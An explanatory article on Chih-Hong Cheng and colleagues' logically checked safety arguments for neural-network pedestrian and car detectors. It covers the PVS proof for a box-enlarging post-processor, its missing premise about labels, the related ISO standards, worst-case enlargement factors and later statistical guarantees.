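# Chih-Hong Cheng's logically sound arguments for machine learning safety measures

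## What problem does Cheng's work address?

Chih-Hong Cheng is a computer scientist in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to prove that a system behaves as its designers intend. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), Cheng and his colleagues Schuster and Burton at Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, translated a safety argument for a pedestrian-detecting neural network into logical formulae. They checked it with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if every step towards it follows, and found that the conclusion did not follow from the stated premises. The argument lacked the premise that the rectangles people had drawn to mark pedestrians in the training images actually surround them.

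The detector takes camera images and outputs a bounding box, a rectangle around the object, for each pedestrian it finds. The rectangles that people draw to label the network's training data are also called bounding boxes. A predicted box is sometimes too small or off to one side, and a car that relies on it may hit the part of the person outside the box. The three authors therefore added a safety post-processor, a fixed step after the network that enlarges every predicted box by a set factor. They had to show that this enlargement is enough.

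### Why a neural network is hard to certify

Engineers certify ordinary safety-critical software by reviewing and testing the code against a written specification of what the program must do. Nobody can write rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and in every light, so the developers of a pedestrian detector collect labelled images instead, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng and seven co-authors concluded that, for certification, the data have become an implicit part of the specification, alongside explicit rules such as those of traffic. Anyone checking whether the specification is right therefore has to examine the data as well.

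How complete such a specification can be depends partly on how many combinations of features it has to cover. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an open-source toolbox for the safety engineering of neural networks. One of its examples sorts road scenes by five features: weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny), time of day (day or night), lane (inner or outer), bend of the road (none, left or right) and road surface (dry or wet). These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, and six photographs of the A9 motorway near Munich cover six of them, or 8.3 per cent. Forty features of two values each would give over a trillion combinations, more than any test fleet will encounter.

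The toolbox requires only that every pair of values from two different features occur somewhere in the data. The example has 57 such pairs, and the six photographs cover 32 of them. As the next scene to record, the program proposes a cloudy night on a dry inner lane with a right-hand bend, which would cover seven more. Developers can reach full coverage of pairs, but this does not rule out failures that occur only when three conditions coincide, such as a missed pedestrian, or failures that depend on a feature nobody listed.

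Gaps like these matter because a network can fail even when its hardware and code have no defects. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg attribute some missed pedestrians to the data-driven process alone. The network classifies its training examples correctly but extrapolates incorrectly between them.

The usual measure of a detector's quality, Intersection-over-Union (IoU), does not help a safety engineer much either. It divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. If a person's label is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, a predicted box that cuts off a quarter of the width but otherwise fits exactly scores 0.75. A box twice as wide and twice as high that contains the whole label scores only 0.25. Yet a car that drives right up to the edge of the smaller box may hit the person, while a car that stays out of the larger box will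 not. Cheng and colleagues made this point in their 2021 paper, assuming that the car's path-planning software adds no safety margin of its own.

### Which standard covers which hazard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the hazards of such a system between two road-vehicle standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It would apply if the network recognised a pedestrian but a memory chip failed and the box never reached the braking system. The current edition is ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018). ISO is preparing a successor, and member bodies are voting on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* in a twelve-week ballot that began on 14 October 2026. The draft still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it has failed.

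Neural networks cause problems in nominal performance, which is covered by ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). In the standard's introduction, ISO (2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and looks for deviations from it, but a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously without any fault. ISO cites machine learning as a case where this matters.

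Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector collected their images in fine weather, and the network later misses a person in falling snow. The standard calls the network's weakness with snow a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can lead to a hazard under certain conditions. The snowfall is the triggering condition, the circumstance in operation that reveals the insufficiency. Whether the car should have been driving itself in snow depends on its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate.

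ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a town centre, where people step out from between parked cars, the misuse itself acts as a triggering condition because nobody prepared the detector for such pedestrians. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the system does not cause the detector's error, but can no longer correct it.

The border with ISO 26262 is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but it separates the two because they need different remedies. A badly drawn label, for example, is hard to classify because it is a mistake someone made during development, like a programming error, but its only visible effect is that the network places its bounding boxes slightly wrong.

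No measure removes every hazard, so under ISO 21448 developers judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures. They first set an acceptance criterion, the tolerable level of risk. In ISO's example, this is a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. They then set a validation target, a measured value used to argue that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO leaves it to the developer to choose the numbers and to supply the reasoning that connects tests on a detector with accidents on a road.

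Cheng, Schuster and Burton complained about this openness in 2021. In their view, the standard's 2019 precursor offered only a high-level methodology and left both the process and the construction of evidence to interpretation. The full first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), followed in June 2022. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on the time after sale. It is still in force, but ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

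ISO has since added a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). This "publicly available specification" (PAS) adapts and extends both older standards for the AI parts of a vehicle. Its additions include a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a life cycle for AI safety, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on managing data sets and on monitoring after release. It also applies more widely than ISO 21448, which covers only cases where safety depends on a vehicle's awareness of its situation. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not under ISO 21448.

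ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles from which each project must build its own safety argument. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. That makes the question Cheng and his co-authors had raised three years earlier, how anyone can tell whether such an argument holds, more important. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a June 2026 paper on language models in cars, judges both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for that purpose. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full international standard to follow it, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

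### Valid and sound arguments

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Many engineers draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links a safety goal to sub-goals, assumptions and evidence. The current standard for the notation is the third version of SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

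The nn-dependability-kit comes with such a diagram. Its top goal is that the neural network functions correctly. Two assumptions exclude software and hardware faults, which in effect leaves those to ISO 26262. The goal is split into four subgoals, for data preparation, training and validation, testing, and operation, each with tools that supply evidence. Coverage of paired conditions supports the claim that the data are complete. A formal verification engine can search for any input, within stated bounds, that would make the network break a given rule. A monitor in the running car warns when the network's internal activity doesn't resemble anything the monitor recorded in training. Burton later took up the question of how developers can weigh such different kinds of evidence together. According to a footnote, the diagram may be incomplete.

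GSN cannot settle that doubt because, although its boxes and arrows follow rules, the text inside the boxes is ordinary prose. A reader who finds the whole argument plausible may not notice that a step is missing. Logic offers a stricter test. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

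Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in daylight and the car drives only in daylight. It follows that the detector finds every pedestrian the car meets. This argument is valid, but it is unsound if the car sometimes drives at dusk, because the second premise would be false. Without that premise, the argument is invalid, and neither a better detector nor more testing in daylight would make it valid.

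Cheng and his co-authors used a theorem prover to check whether their arguments were valid. The title of their 2021 paper calls the arguments "logically sound", which in the strict sense also requires true premises, and a prover cannot establish whether the premises hold on the road. They describe one of these premises, that the network behaves in its ODD just as it does on the training data, as extremely strong.

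### How Cheng and Burton came to the problem

Cheng took a master's degree in electrical engineering in Taiwan in 2008 and a doctorate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich in 2012. His early papers, listed by TU München, are about automatically constructing controllers from logical specifications and about algorithms for solving games. This work starts with a precise specification and derives everything else from it. His next employers included fortiss, the research institute of the state of Bavaria for software-intensive systems, and the car-parts supplier DENSO, where he was a technical manager and the components under study had no such specification. Fraunhofer IKS's *Chih-Hong Cheng* describes him as one of the pioneers of algorithms for formally verifying neural networks.

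He later headed the department for the safety assurance of AI at Fraunhofer IKS. He also helped draft ISO/PAS 8800, and Automotive IQ's *Chih-Hong Cheng*, a speaker biography from the time, lists him as an expert and sub-team leader. In 2024 he moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. According to the University of Oldenburg's *Chih-Hong Cheng*, he now holds its professorship for Safety and Explainability of Learning Systems and keeps a link with Chalmers.

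Simon Burton brought the perspective of the people who have to sign off a vehicle. He completed a doctorate at York in 2001 on the verification of safety-critical software, then spent about two decades in the car industry, finishing as Director of Vehicle Systems Safety at Bosch, before joining the leadership of Fraunhofer IKS in September 2020. He also convened the ISO working group on AI in road vehicles and led the ISO/PAS 8800 project. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), he lists the questions behind his research: how safe is safe enough, how to engineer a system to that level, and how to argue that it has reached it. A logician can check that argument only after somebody has decided how safe is safe enough, and Burton had experience in turning a vague demand for safety into goals that a developer can test.

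Burton and Cheng both had earlier work to correct. The 2021 paper lists several safety arguments that lack a sound logical link between low-level claims and high-level goals, including a 2017 paper of which Burton was the first author. It criticizes a paper that Cheng wrote at DENSO in 2020 on similar grounds. The nn-dependability-kit, which Audi used in a proprietary version to improve a component for automated motorway driving, had gathered evidence about existing networks. In *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, Cheng (2020) changed the network itself, a detector that finds cars in laser-scanner data. He defined a critical area near the vehicle, where a missed object is an immediate danger, and trained the network to keep its errors in that area within a fixed tolerance rather than to match the labels exactly. Detectors usually produce several overlapping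 boxes for one object and keep the most probable. Cheng's version draws one large box around them all, since nobody knows in operation which is right. He also proved how much margin the planning software must add to the predicted box, for a given tolerance, so that the enlarged box contains the label. According to the 2021 paper, however, there is no logical derivation of how the larger box serves the safety goal. The criticism is fair, because Cheng proved that the box plus the margin contains the label, not that it contains the actual car that the vehicle must avoid.

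## How does the paper turn a safety argument into a proof?

A high IoU does not make a detection safe, so Cheng, Schuster and Burton first needed another definition of a correct detection. Benchmarks commonly count a prediction as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. For a label 10 units wide and 20 high, an 8 by 20 prediction inside the label is correct by this rule (160/200, or 0.8) and a 20 by 30 prediction around it is incorrect (200/600, or 0.33), although only the larger prediction covers the whole label.

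In the 2021 paper, a detection is safe if the predicted box contains the label. This definition assumes that the motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path, keeps the car out of the predicted box but adds no margin around it.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later tightened this definition in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, which works with three-dimensional boxes and adds a condition on distance. Seen from the car, the predicted box must enclose the labelled box and be no farther away. Without the distance condition, a large enough box placed too far down the road could still enclose the object in the camera's view, and the car would brake too late. They grade enclosure by dividing the overlap by the area of the label alone, which would give the two boxes above scores of 0.8 and 1. In simulated driving, a combination of their safety score and a standard benchmark score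 had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, against 0.699 for mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors.

### From a measured maximum to a fixed factor

After the detector has discarded duplicate boxes for the same object, the post-processor multiplies the width of each remaining box by one fixed factor and the height by another. To find these factors, the developers run the trained network on the training images and work out how much each predicted box would have to grow to contain its label. They keep the largest factor in each dimension, which in the paper's example is 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

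Suppose the 8-by-20 prediction shares its left edge with the 10-by-20 label, and boxes grow evenly about their centres. The centre of the prediction is then 6 units from the label's right edge, so the box must be 12 units wide to reach it. This is 1.5 times its original width, although only a fifth of the label was uncovered. With the paper's factors, the box grows to 15.2 by 24 and contains the label with a margin on every side, but its IoU drops from 0.8 to about 0.55.

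Every box more than doubles in area (1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28), including those that were already correct. Because each factor is a maximum, a single bad prediction in the training data can set the factor for every box. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) later replaced the measured maximum with a mathematically derived worst-case factor.

### Where the first argument breaks off

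The authors first wrote a semi-formal assurance case for the post-processor and then translated it into logic. In the formulae below, d is a camera image, net(d) is the box the network predicts, and enlarge is the post-processor. For each image, label(d) is the box a person drew, and person(d) is a box that marks where the pedestrian really is. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then".

The claim about the training data, E2, is that the enlarged boxes cover the labels:

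E2: for every d, training(d) ⇒ covers(enlarge(net(d)), label(d))

The goal, G1, is that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian wherever the car is designed to drive:

G1: for every d, ODD(d) ⇒ covers(enlarge(net(d)), person(d))

A third formula, E1, is meant to carry results from the training data to the road. Here P is any relation between two boxes, f is any operation on a predicted box, and g is any function that assigns a box to an image:

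E1: for every P, f and g, if training(d) ⇒ P(f(net(d)), g(d)) for every d, then ODD(d) ⇒ P(f(net(d)), g(d)) for every d

In words, whatever holds for the network's output on all training images also holds on all images in the ODD.

Here P is "covers", f is the post-processor and g is the label. E2 supplies the "if" part of E1, so together they imply that the enlarged boxes cover the labels in the ODD. For an image from the road, the label is the box that someone would draw if asked. The argument does not prove that the enlarged boxes cover the person, which is the goal, because neither premise mentions the person. If everyone who labelled the images had drawn boxes that ended at the knees, E1 and E2 could both be true and the enlarged boxes could still leave people's feet uncovered.

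The gap is easy to overlook in prose, partly because machine learning researchers usually call the label itself the "ground truth". The 2021 formalisation uses that name for the pedestrian's real position and gives the label a separate symbol. If the authors had written "pedestrian" for both, the theorem prover would have accepted the argument in its first form without exposing the gap.

*Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon's sceptical survey of twenty papers that propose formalising such arguments, gives an example of a mistake that goes undetected in this way. A short logic program derives that the fictional Desert Bank is next to a river from the premises that it is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. Each step is formally correct, but "bank" means something different in each premise, and only a human reader can see that.

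### The completed proof

To close the gap, the authors added two premises. E3 is the one about the people who drew the labels:

E3: for every d, training(d) ⇒ covers(label(d), person(d))

E4 is a fact about boxes. If box a covers box b, and b covers box c, then a covers c:

E4: for all boxes a, b and c, covers(a, b) and covers(b, c) ⇒ covers(a, c)

The prover needed E4, even though it looks too obvious to write down. The authors used PVS, a general-purpose verification system from the research institute SRI International, and declared "covers" as a bare symbol, so PVS had only the premises' information about it. If they had defined covering through the coordinates of the four edges, PVS could have proved E4, and the argument would have needed one fewer assumption.

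The proof goes through an intermediate result, lemma E5, that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian in every training image:

E5: for every d, training(d) ⇒ covers(enlarge(net(d)), person(d))

To prove it, the authors replace "every image" with one arbitrary training image, d1. By E2, the enlarged prediction covers the label in d1, and by E3, the label covers the person. They then apply E4 to these three boxes and conclude that the enlarged prediction covers the person. Because d1 was arbitrary, the result holds for every training image. The proof takes eight commands in PVS, the last of which tells the system to finish by itself.

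Proving G1 takes only three more steps. The authors cite E1 and E5, and PVS finds the right substitution: "covers" for P, the post-processor for f, and the person for g. The link from label to person must be established before E1 extends the result to the ODD, because nobody labels the images a car takes on the road, so E3 applies only to training images.

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, had already translated the top level of a safety argument about a control system into PVS in the same style, with bare symbols for notions such as "the system handles hazard h". Some of his premises state that reviewers have read a document and found it adequate. PVS checked the example in seconds and listed the premises it had used, but people still had to judge whether the documents were adequate. Cheng and his co-authors applied the method to a single component and a single kind of error,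 so they could make claims about boxes and images instead of documents.

Even so, the proof contains no geometry and no numbers, not even the factors 1.9 and 1.2, because "enlarge" is also an undefined symbol. PVS would accept the same proof for a post-processor that left every box unchanged, as long as someone asserted E2. Whether the enlargement is big enough depends on the measurement behind E2, which PVS does not check.

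### How far the premises can be trusted

E2 is well supported because the developers chose the factors to make it true on the training images, and they can confirm it by rerunning the network and the post-processor on those images.

E3 is more doubtful. Annotators are usually told to draw a tight box, which leaves no margin. The premise covers every training image, so a single label that cuts off a hand makes it false. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several people independently mark and check the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street images. They found that at least 18 per cent of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurately placed.

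A larger study by the same group covers more kinds of object. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) counted 7,167 misaligned boxes in KITTI, equal to 18.1 per cent of the original labels. In the validation images of Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, they counted 1,255, equal to about 12 per cent of the 10,180 original labels. Small objects account for much of this. When they looked only at objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly certain, the KITTI figure fell to 5.5 per cent.

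These figures show that labels are often wrong, but they do not measure how often E3 fails. Penquitt and colleagues call a label misaligned if its IoU with the corrected box is between 0.1 and 0.5. By this definition, a label that is far too big counts as misaligned even if it covers the person, while a label with an IoU of 0.9 that leaves out a foot does not. An audit for E3 would have to check whether any part of the pedestrian lies outside the label. Developers could also add a margin to every label before they measure the enlargement, but this would make the factors larger.

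The premise that the authors themselves call extremely strong is E1, which carries results from the training data to the road. A short derivation that the paper does not contain shows how strong it is. E1 applies to every function g that assigns a box to an image, including artificial ones:

1. Choose two different boxes, b1 and b2.
2. Let g return b1 for every training image and b2 for every other image.
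3. Let P be the property that the second of the two boxes is b1. On the training images, P holds by construction.
4. By E1, P then holds on every image in the ODD, so g returns b1 for all of them.
5. But g returns b1 only for training images. Every image in the ODD is therefore a training image.

No real car meets this condition. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour, and hardly any of them will match a training image pixel for pixel. The argument with E1 as written is therefore valid but unsound for any car on a real road.

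The proof is easy to repair because it uses only one instance of E1. The authors could assume only that if the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrian in every training image, they also do so in every image in the ODD. The artificial function g is then no longer a problem, and the proof still works. However, lemma E5 has already established the "if" part, so the weaker premise is true exactly when G1 is true. The developers can't justify this last step by logic and have to find out by experiment whether factors measured on training images are large enough for images outside the training set.

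Graydon had already described this kind of step. An arguer who hastily generalises from some cases to all can write the generalisation as a deductive rule, and a proof checker cannot verify that the set of cases is complete. He cites a review of three safety arguments that found 45 flaws, four of them hasty generalisations. The flaws were of seven kinds, none of which was strictly a matter of logical form.

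Safety cases for the most capable AI models also depend on both logic and evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires every step to be logically valid and evidence to make the lowest-level claims credible. One of its examples is a promise to take a model offline within seven days of discovering a new type of attack. Good incident monitoring and emergency protocols do not logically guarantee this. An extra premise can make the step valid, but its plausibility then depends on how well that premise stands up to objections. Burton has moved towards using degrees of belief for such steps, as in Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*.

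### What the formulae leave out

In the PVS model, the network is a function that assigns exactly one box to each image, so the model can't represent a street with two pedestrians or an empty one. More seriously, it can't represent a pedestrian whom the network misses altogether, because the function always returns a box. The same goes for a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked. The post-processor can't help in either case, because it only enlarges existing boxes, and the developers can measure the enlargement only where they have both a prediction and a label.

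Later simulation results suggest that this omission matters. Liao and colleagues report that their score for how safely the boxes cover the objects, which considers only detected objects, had a correlation of 0.814 with the collision rate. The correlation was 0.806 for the benchmark's own overall score and 0.925 for the average of the two scores, which accounts for both missed objects and unsafe boxes.

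The motion planner is missing from the premises too. G1 is about rectangles in an image and does not contain the word "collision". Proving that the car will not hit the pedestrian would require at least two more premises, that the planner never lets the car enter an enlarged box and that the car correctly judges where on the road the box belongs. A rectangle in a camera image does not determine that location. The authors state their assumption about the planner in prose, so the proof would still pass if the planner were replaced with one that let the car enter an enlarged box.

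### Whether the effort pays off

The proof takes only eleven commands, but somebody first has to turn the prose into formulae, which few safety engineers do routinely. Cheng and his co-authors argue that the effort is worthwhile when developers update an argument repeatedly, as they must whenever they collect new images and retrain the network. If the width factor then rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the proof still holds and developers need to renew only the evidence for E2. The proof fails at the next run if someone deletes the premise about the labels while tidying up. The exercise also led the authors to object to the Dempster-Shafer rules, a common method for calculating confidence in such arguments.

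Rushby similarly doubted that a human reviewer would reliably notice if someone slightly altered a sound safety case so that it no longer held. He regarded the benefit of formal checking as a hypothesis and called for experiments to test it.

Graydon found no substantial evidence for that benefit in any of the twenty papers he surveyed, including Rushby's. He also warned that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who cannot read formal logic may be unable to follow a formalised argument. If this leads them to make more mistakes than the prover finds, formalisation makes the system less safe. He proposed having volunteers review arguments with and without a check for logical gaps, and measuring the time they take and the gaps they miss.

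The 2021 paper gives one case in which a prover exposed a real gap, but it does not compare the prover with human reviewers. The finished argument has only four premises, so a careful engineer might well have asked whether the labels were right without a prover. Rushby expected real safety cases to be "large, but simple", however, and a missing premise is much harder to spot among hundreds of claims.

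## How large must the enlargement be, and will it hold on the road?

An enlargement factor measured on training images may be too small for some prediction on the road. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, February 2022) instead calculates how much the predicted box must grow in the worst case, assuming only that its IoU with the label is at least some number α.

The post-processor multiplies the width and height of the box by k = (2 − α)/α and keeps its centre fixed. This is the smallest factor that guarantees the enlarged box covers the label. The theorem applies to boxes with horizontal and vertical sides. The factor is 1.22 for α = 0.9, 3 for α = 0.5 and 19 for α = 0.1.

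### Why no smaller factor will do

The proof starts from the overlap of the two boxes and turns to the prediction only at the end:

1. The two boxes together cover at least the area of the label, so an IoU of α or more means that the overlap fills at least a fraction α of the label.
2. The overlap lies inside the label, so it is no wider and no higher. Even if the whole shortfall is in the width, the overlap is at least α times as wide as the label. The same goes for the height.
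3. The overlap has furthest to grow when it sits flush against one side of the label. If the label has width 1 and the overlap width α, the overlap extends α/2 from its centre and has to extend 1 − α/2. Dividing the second number by the first gives (2 − α)/α.
4. The prediction contains the overlap, and it still does after both have grown by the same factor about their own centres. The enlarged prediction therefore covers the label too.

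The 8-by-20 prediction from the previous section, flush with one side of a 10-by-20 label, is an example of the worst case. Its IoU is 0.8, so the formula gives k = 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, exactly the factor required to cover the label. Its height also grows from 20 to 30, although it already matched the label's.

Developers can also use the formula in reverse. A factor k is certain to be enough only if the IoU is at least 2/(1 + k). The 2021 paper uses factors of 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. The smaller factor requires the higher IoU, so the IoU would have to be at least 0.91 for every pedestrian, well above the usual benchmark threshold of 0.5.

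### How much a planner's buffer helps

At α = 0.5, every box triples in width and height and covers nine times its original area, which would leave a car little room in traffic. But many motion planners already keep a fixed distance from every box, and Schuster and colleagues let this buffer replace part of the enlargement. If the planner adds a buffer X on each side and the widest object is W wide, the width's enlargement factor falls from k to k − 2X/W, though never below 1.

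Their example is a car 250 cm wide and 700 cm long, the largest size they find in German traffic law. It looks widest when its diagonal lies across the line of sight, at √(250² + 700²) = 743 cm. A buffer of 50 cm reduces the factor from 3 to 3 − 100/743 = 2.87.

This is slightly more cautious than necessary. The paper's formula divides by the full width of the car, but in the worst case the predicted box is only half as wide, so the buffer is larger relative to the box and a factor of 2.73 is enough. Either way, the buffer replaces little of the enlargement. By the same formula, the planner would need a buffer of 7.43 m on each side to avoid enlarging the box at α = 0.5, and 0.82 m at α = 0.9.

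### Measured factors on simulated images

To compare the worst case with a detector's actual behavior, Cheng and his coauthors trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, on 820 images from the driving simulator CARLA, with another 208 for testing. For each threshold α, they took the predicted car boxes whose IoU with their labels was at least α and measured how much wider each box had to be to cover its label.

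| α | Worst-case factor | Measured maximum | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.000 | 4.400 | 1.083 | 0.176 | 2.141 |
| 0.3 | 5.667 | 2.360 | 1.078 | 0.130 | 1.857 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 0.118 | 1.780 |
| 0.7 | 1.857 | 1.588 | 1.057 | 0.078 | 1.524 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 0.030 | 1.202 |

At α = 0.5, the average box needs to be only 7.5 per cent wider, and the worst measured box needs a factor of 2.261, while the theorem allows for 3. Cheng and his colleagues suggest that developers could also use the mean plus a margin in place of the maximum, but that would be a mistake with this data because the measured maximum lies about ten standard deviations above the mean. Even a margin of six standard deviations, which gives a factor of 1.78, would have left part of at least one training car uncovered. The mean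 plus six standard deviations exceeds the measured maximum at only one of the nine thresholds they tried, 0.9.

Most boxes need almost no enlargement and a few need a lot, so the standard deviation is a poor guide to the extremes. A footnote applies Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. If the measured mean and variance are the true ones, the inequality guarantees only that fewer than 2.78 per cent of boxes, about one in 36, lie more than six standard deviations from the mean.

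All these factors come from the training images. The paper does not report how often any of them covers the labels in the 208 test images, which would have directly tested whether a measured factor carries over to new data.

### Whether the theorem avoids generalising from data

Schuster and colleagues say that the 2021 method's guarantee assumes that results carry over from the training data to new data, and that their worst-case derivation does not need this assumption. This is true of the theorem, which is a fact about rectangles. To apply it to a car, however, developers must also assume that the IoU is at least α for every object the car meets. They have to infer this from labelled images, because IoU can't be measured on the road, where there are no labels. They must also extend premise E3, that the labels cover the people, from the training images to the road, because the theorem guarantees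 only that the enlarged box covers the label.

The theorem still helps, because the new premise is much weaker than E1, under which every property of the training data also holds on the road. The detector may make errors on the road that it never made in training, as long as the IoU stays above α. This condition is easy to miss, though. The abstract of the February preprint states it, but the abstract of the version published that August, *Formally Compensating Performance Limitations for Imprecise 2D Object Detection* (2022), omits it.

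The detector in the experiment did not even meet the condition for α = 0.5 on its own training images. The largest enlargement factor measured was 4.4 for boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 and 2.36 for those with at least 0.2, so at least one box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2 needed a factor of 4.4. Tripling its width would have left part of the car uncovered. The paper does not discuss this box, which may have been paired with the label of a neighbouring car.

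Missed objects break the condition altogether, and the authors leave them to future work. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, give an idea of how common they are. They set the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x, a larger detector of the same family, so that it would miss no more than 20 per cent of objects on clear days. The detector discards any box that scores below this threshold. At night, with the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 per cent. They count an object as missed if no box of the right class overlaps it enough, so the figures include badly placed boxes as well as absent ones.

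Proving the condition for a given network is not yet feasible. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, note that even a basic method for bounding the outputs of a YOLO network may need over 5,000 GB of memory. They therefore test random variations of a photograph in which no pixel value changes by more than two steps out of 255. With 37,000 samples, they can show with 98 per cent confidence that the detector still finds a given object, at an IoU of at least 0.5 or 0.7, in at least 98 per cent of such variations. This guarantee covers only near-copies of one photograph, so it does not extend to the unphotographed streets where a car must also drive safely.

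### Matching the test set to the road

Cheng's later work deals more directly with whether test results hold on the road. A miss rate measured on a test set is misleading if the car meets a different mix of scenes. This change in the inputs is called covariate shift. Developers could correct for it by labelling new images from the road, but often they cannot collect any. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose adjusting the old test set instead.

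While the car drives, it records how strongly selected neurons in the network respond to each image. It keeps only a histogram for each neuron, showing the share of images in each range of values, so no pictures need to leave the car. A program then removes as few images as possible from the test set so that, for every neuron and range, the share in the test set is within a small tolerance of the share on the road. The developers then measure the detector's performance again on the remaining images.

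Suppose a test set has 900 daytime and 100 night-time images, each showing one pedestrian, and the detector misses 5 per cent by day and 30 per cent at night. The overall miss rate is 7.5 per cent. If 40 per cent of the images in operation are taken at night, and the neurons respond differently by day and night, the program removes 750 daytime images. The miss rate on the remaining 150 daytime and 100 night-time images is 15 per cent, twice the original estimate.

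With many neurons, choosing which images to remove is difficult because each removal changes every histogram. The paper expresses the task as an integer program, an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each image that may be removed, and uses a standard solver.

They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Sevens, eights and nines each made up about 20 per cent of their test set, far more than in the 5,300 images that stood in for the data from operation. They monitored 20 neurons near the output, with a tolerance of one percentage point. With up to 20,000 removable images, a laptop usually found the solution in under 15 minutes. In most runs, the mix of digits in the reduced test set came closer to the mix in operation, although the program used only neuron values.

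The paper describes these results as preliminary. It does not report whether the network's error rate on the reduced test set matched its error rate on the 5,300 images, which a safety engineer would want to know. The digits also looked the same in both sets, and only their frequencies differed. Removing images from a test set cannot make it represent conditions it lacks, such as snow.

The method also assumes that the neurons adequately reflect what is in front of the camera, which is least certain for missed objects. If the network does not respond to a pedestrian in dark clothing, its neurons may behave as they do for an empty street. The program would then keep images of empty streets, where there is nobody to miss, and the estimate would be too low.

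### From certainty to probability

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that systems with AI components need. Exact verification works only for small networks. Methods that calculate approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while the networks in real systems have millions. Testing scales better, but the usual measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a network correlate only weakly with the defects the tests find. Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that any network for a real application can be free of failures, because failures are too easy to find.

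They propose a weaker claim, that with confidence greater than 1 − δ, the probability of an error is at most ε, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. By a standard calculation, developers need about 3,000 independent images from operation without a single failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector fails on at most one image in a thousand. For one in a million, they need about three million. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces that many in 28 hours. But successive pictures are nearly identical and so not independent, and somebody has to check each result.

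Verification would take two steps. Engineers would first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, because some perception errors do not affect how the car drives. They would then analyse the network by itself and use a formal method to extend the network's guarantee to the whole system.

The guarantee for the network depends on a monitor that runs alongside it. The monitor groups the network's internal responses to known inputs into regions, and marks each region as good or bad depending on whether the network's decisions there were right. On the road, it accepts a decision if the network's response falls in a good region and rejects it if the response falls in a bad one. The paper describes how to bound the probability that the monitor is wrong within a region, and how to estimate the probability that the next input falls within a known region. It leaves the formula that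 combines the two to future work, so it does not yet establish the guarantee.

Later that year, *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (Seferis, Burton and colleagues, including Cheng, 2023) used conformal prediction. This technique uses a set of labelled images to choose a safety margin that keeps the error rate on new images below a chosen limit. The paper's version covers missed objects and wrong classes as well as badly placed boxes, so it fills the main gap in the 2022 theorem.

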